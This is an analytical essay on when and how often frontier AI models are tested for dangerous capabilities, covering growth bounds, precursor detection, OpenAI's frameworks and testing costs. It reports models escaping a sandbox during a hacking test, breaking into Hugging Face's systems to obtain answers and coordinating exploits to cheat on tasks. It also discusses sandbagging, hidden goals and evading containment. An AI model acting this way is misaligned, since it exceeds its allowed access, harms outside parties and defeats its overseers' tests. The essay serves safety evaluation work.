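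Automated tests come first. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached one of the levels. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for a deeper study, in which experts might try to misuse the model or run laboratory trials. The tests for biological weapons cover the work from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures.

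OpenAI tries to measure the most an attacker could get out of the model. It tests a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). If the company planned to publish the weights, it would also fine-tune the model, because attackers could do the same.

A model can score high on a dangerous-capability evaluation without making harm more likely. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a study in which non-experts tried to write a protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used a frontier model as for those who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the practical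 work.

### The step from one test to the next

A developer who relies on a low score until the next test assumes that a model that lacks the skill now will still lack it then. This assumption is justified only if there is a known limit on how fast the skill can grow. Without one, the developer cannot rule out that the model will gain the skill in the next week of training, even if the test is perfect.

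The loss can't supply this limit for a rare skill. Suppose that the skill affects a share f of all tokens, and that the aggregate loss falls by δ between two tests. If predictions on the other tokens don't get worse on average, the task loss can fall by at most

δ / f

With the refitted Hoffmann constants from the earlier example, quadrupling compute lowers the loss by about 0.03 nats. For a skill that affects one token in ten million, the task loss could then fall by up to 300,000 nats. A fall of a few nats can take a model from guessing to near certainty, so this limit doesn't rule out such a jump. The limit would hold the fall to half a nat or less only if the skill affected at least 6% of all tokens.

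Developers can sometimes use results from earlier models to estimate how much a score might rise by the next test. If scores on a hacking test have never risen by more than ten points between tests, a developer might assume that they won't rise by fifty next time. That assumption is reasonable for a skill that has been improving for a while, but much weaker for one that no model has shown, such as the skills on which Du and colleagues' small models still scored no better than chance.

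Reinforcement learning on a single task has a real speed limit if it uses plain gradient training. As noted earlier, the success rate p can then grow no faster than G²p², where G depends on the network. Integrating this gives the least time in which p can rise from p₀ to p₁:

(1/p₀ − 1/p₁) / G²

Suppose the skill becomes dangerous at a success rate of 10%. Zero successes in 1,000 attempts puts p₀ below about 0.3%, so the part in brackets is at least 323. Zero successes in 10,000 attempts raises that minimum to 3,323. Ten times as many attempts, if all fail, therefore guarantee a minimum amount of training before the skill becomes dangerous that is about ten times as large, and a developer could use this minimum to schedule the next test.

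Developers can't use the formula this way yet because they don't know G for a large model, and training on related tasks could raise the success rate faster. The lower bounds for parity don't help either. They limit how soon a network can learn the puzzle from the start of training, but a checkpoint that scores 50% may already have done most of the training it needs.

### How often to look for a precursor

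A developer who knows an internal precursor of a skill can test for the precursor instead of the skill, but only after the precursor appears and before the skill does. In Howe's copying experiments, the precursor appeared after about 84% of the training that the skill required.

Suppose a developer tests a model after 100, 400 and 1,600 billion training tokens. The precursor appears at 840 billion and the skill at 1,000 billion. The test at 400 billion is too early to find the precursor, and by the test at 1,600 billion the skill is already present. At the same ratio, the 400-billion test would have given a warning only if the skill had been due before 476 billion.

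More generally, let each test come after m times as much training as the one before, and let the precursor appear at a fraction r of the time to the skill. If the skill is equally likely to appear at any point between two tests on a logarithmic scale, the chance that a test falls in the warning window is

ln(1/r) / ln m

up to a maximum of 1. For r = 0.84, this gives:

| Increase in training between tests | Chance of a test in the window | Tests in a hundredfold increase |
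|---|---|---|
| 15% | 100% | 33 |
| 50% | 43% | 11 |
| Twofold | 25% | 7 |
| Fourfold | 13% | 3 |
| Tenfold | 8% | 2 |

With tests at every fourfold increase, about one run in eight has a test inside the window. In the example, testing at every 15% increase would put a test at about 925 billion tokens, in time to find the precursor.

Finding the skill is useful only if there is time to act. Suppose training continues while developers analyse the result and add safeguards, and this takes as long as 5% of the training that leads up to the skill. The fourfold schedule then gives enough notice in only about 9% of runs, and the 15% schedule in 88%. Pausing training after each test would avoid losing this time, but would leave hardware idle.

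The 84% is also only a typical figure from very small models. It ranged from 74% to 90% in Howe's runs, and at the top of that range the 15% schedule would miss a quarter of the windows. The ratio applies to training steps within one run, so developers can't assume it holds when they compare finished models of different sizes.

Forecasting methods that work further ahead require less frequent testing. Fine-tuning gave successful forecasts at 1.9 to 4.3 times less compute than the skill required, depending on the task. If tests are run each time training compute quadruples, a 1.9-fold window will contain a test 46% of the time, and a 4.3-fold window always will.

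### What prompts a test under current rules

In the first version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) planned to run tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Testing at every doubling is more frequent than testing at every fourfold increase, as in the example, but it would still miss three out of four of the 84% windows.

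The 2025 version ties tests mainly to deployment. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, and any agent substantially more capable than earlier ones, even if only its own staff will use the agent. It retests a model after a major change in how people can use it, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. During development, OpenAI tests a checkpoint if its forecasts and threat models suggest the model could pose a severe risk before release.

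A skill that appeared without warning would defeat this last rule, because the forecast would give no reason to test. Small updates pose a similar problem. The framework covers them if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but the company may not know about the increase until it tests the update.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company plans to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Legal compute thresholds partly determine which models the framework covers, but direct tests determine their risk levels. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises to update a model's safety report if it has reason to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example because further training has changed what the model can do. It also decides every six months whether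 the reports on its most capable models need an update, and may run lighter tests when it releases a new version.

The six-monthly decision isn't a commitment to repeat the full tests, and models' hacking abilities can improve a lot in six months. CSIS cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that the length of hacking tasks models can complete has been doubling every few months. If it doubles every four months, it almost triples between reviews. Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, so reviewers relying on the trend could have expected its level of skill one review too late.

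The governance framework also includes safety margins. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may find better ways to prompt it or connect it to tools. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. With no known limit on how fast capabilities can grow between tests, these margins help because a model slightly below the threshold when tested can still get the stricter safeguards. How much they help depends on their size compared with what the model could gain before the next test.

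### Astra and the rules written since

OpenAI's handling of its model Astra illustrates these rules. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger safeguards during training, partly because early evidence suggested that the model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began work on another version of the framework. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. A safety margin is meant to ensure that a company strengthens its safeguards before it is sure a model has reached a threshold, as OpenAI did here.

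Later that September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. A convincing safety case for continuing a run would have to cover the skills the model might gain before the next check, so it would need the same limit on growth.

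OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safeguards for research, staff use and public release. During research, the company keeps models in sandboxes, which are isolated computer environments. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), adds that models train without internet access, that work stops automatically if monitoring detects a connection, and that the company can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds. These measures can limit the damage from a skill even if no test has found it, though a model good enough at hacking might get around them.

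None of these documents uses pretraining loss to decide whether a model is dangerous. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that Pachocki wants shared safety standards under which companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. Such a limit could be useful even if nobody knew which skills would appear below it, because it would give developers time to prepare. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which skills would appear at which loss.

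Kaplan objects that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A company could then stay within the limit and still train a model with a dangerous capability.

### Three reasons for a reassuring result

A developer may see no sign of a dangerous skill because the model doesn't have it yet, the model has it but the test didn't bring it out, or nobody tested for it. Testing more often mainly helps in the first case.

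If a test fails to bring out a skill, repeating it every week will probably miss the skill again. Testers need to try different prompts, better tools, more attempts or fine-tuning. The parity models of Tsilivis and colleagues, for example, gave correct solutions only in sampled answers. In such cases, an apparent sudden gain in skill may come from better testing, with no change in the weights or the loss.

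A model might also deliberately score below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The 2025 framework tells testers to counteract this or to assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model could have scored. Barez and colleagues warn that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. Inspecting the network's internals might uncover knowledge that is missing from the model's answers, but that again requires knowing what to look for.

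The developer has no score for skills that nobody has thought of. The 2023 framework called these "unknown unknowns" and assigned a team to look for them, partly by watching how people misused the models. The 2025 framework separately lists possible dangers that are not yet ready for full tracking. One of its conditions for tracking a danger closely is that testers can measure it. This is sensible, but it means that the dangers people understand least get the least testing.

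Ordinary operating records can reveal dangerous capabilities that scheduled tests don't cover. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from an isolated environment during a hacking evaluation and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to get the answers. According to one timeline in the CSIS article, models in training had already used shared infrastructure weeks earlier to coordinate exploits and cheat on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI found this activity after it caused an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. The outage had therefore given OpenAI evidence of a dangerous skill before the breach.

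### When steady progress causes a sudden rise in harm

Even if a skill grows slowly and every test measures it correctly, the harm can rise suddenly. Suppose each attempt at online fraud with a model costs a criminal $5 and a success brings in $500. The fraud is profitable only if more than 1% of attempts succeed. If the success rate starts at 0.25% and doubles every six months, it reaches 1% after a year, and until then the criminal would lose money. Six months later, the rate is 2% and each attempt makes an average profit of $5. Many people may therefore start using the model for fraud at about the same time, even though its skill has grown at the same pace throughout.

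The success rate at which a capability becomes dangerous depends on how much is lost with each failure. If a hacking program can retry unnoticed, and its attempts are independent, a 1% success rate gives it a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in about 460 attempts. The same rate would be almost useless in a laboratory where every failure wastes weeks of work and scarce materials.

Reducing the need for human help can have a similar effect. Suppose a criminal group has one expert who can rescue ten stalled attacks a day. If half of all attacks stall, the group can run 20 a day. If 10% stall, it can run 100, and if 1% stall, 1,000. The last improvement raises the test score only from 90% to 99%, but it allows ten times as many attacks.

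CSIS compares gaining the ability to cause a particular harm to climbing a ladder to a gate. The rungs are the money, expertise, materials and other things a particular person or group needs, and the gate is the point at which they can cause the harm. A model that supplies one more rung makes little difference to someone who lacks five others, but that rung may be all a well-equipped group was missing.

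Evaluators therefore need to choose the lowest success rate they want to detect, then run enough attempts to detect it. About 500 attempts are enough for a success rate of 1%.

### What the Alignment Project asks of theorists

The UK AI Security Institute says in its research agenda *Learning Theory* that we lack a concise theory connecting jumps in capability to the small weight updates that produce them. It asks which few quantities might summarise a training run with billions of weights, and whether developers could track them efficiently enough to intervene before a harmful change.

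Several of the institute's questions concern the measurements discussed earlier. It asks whether the local learning coefficient, measured during pretraining or fine-tuning, can predict sudden changes in a model's skills or honesty, and how much of a model's later behaviour depends on its random starting weights. It also asks how such transitions work in reinforcement learning, where the training data change as the model improves, and says it knows of no earlier work on this question.

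The agenda also suggests looking for a measurable sign that a model is hiding a goal that differs from its training objective, and raises the question of whether simple scaling laws could forecast the model size at which this sign would rise sharply. A hidden goal would be harder to forecast than most skills, because a model that has one may try to look the same on every test.

Developers could schedule tests without a full predictive theory. They need an upper limit on how fast a skill can grow from a given checkpoint, and even a quite pessimistic limit could be useful. A proof that a skill takes at least another 10% of the training so far to develop would be enough to set the next test date, even if the skill usually took ten times that long. A forecast that is accurate on average does not rule out the skill developing before the next test.

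### What denser testing would cost

Automated tests can take little compute compared with training. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, with 1,000 attempts at each and 20,000 tokens per attempt, for a total of 2 billion tokens. Generating a token takes roughly a third as many operations as training on one, so for a run with 10 trillion training tokens, the test would use about 0.007% of the training compute. A developer who started testing when the run was 1% complete, and tested again each time the number of training tokens grew by 15%, would run 33 tests and use about 0.2% of the training compute in total.

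Detecting much rarer successes takes more compute. With 100,000 attempts per task, the same schedule would use about 22% of the training compute. That is a lot, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%, so at least one company has accepted a similar overhead for safety. Developers could also postpone most of the attempts until a test that uses less compute showed a change.

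Expert studies are harder to scale because laboratory trials take time and a specialist can't repeat a month-long investigation at every checkpoint. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and has built more automated tests to keep up. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, replied that automation had helped the company find "a good balance". Frequent automated tests are good for noticing change, but they are a poor substitute for experts if they fail to bring out a model's skill.

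More tests also produce more false alarms. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 33 independent tests have a 28% chance of at least one, compared with 3% for three tests. Stopping a large run for every alarm would be costly, and staff might begin to ignore the alarms. A developer could avoid some unnecessary pauses by first repeating the test on the same checkpoint.

Denser testing is probably worthwhile for automated hacking tests, because models' skills are improving quickly, a program can often check the result, and each attempt costs little. For biological weapons, better elicitation and laboratory studies may add more than repeating the same questions. CSIS recommends that government agencies require recurring tests of the frontier systems they buy, and new tests after any material change in a model's performance. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan's proposals include having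 outside evaluators work within the companies.

Tests of dangerous skills can also cause harm. The models that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test. If developers run such tests more often, they need an environment that can contain a model more capable than the last result suggested.
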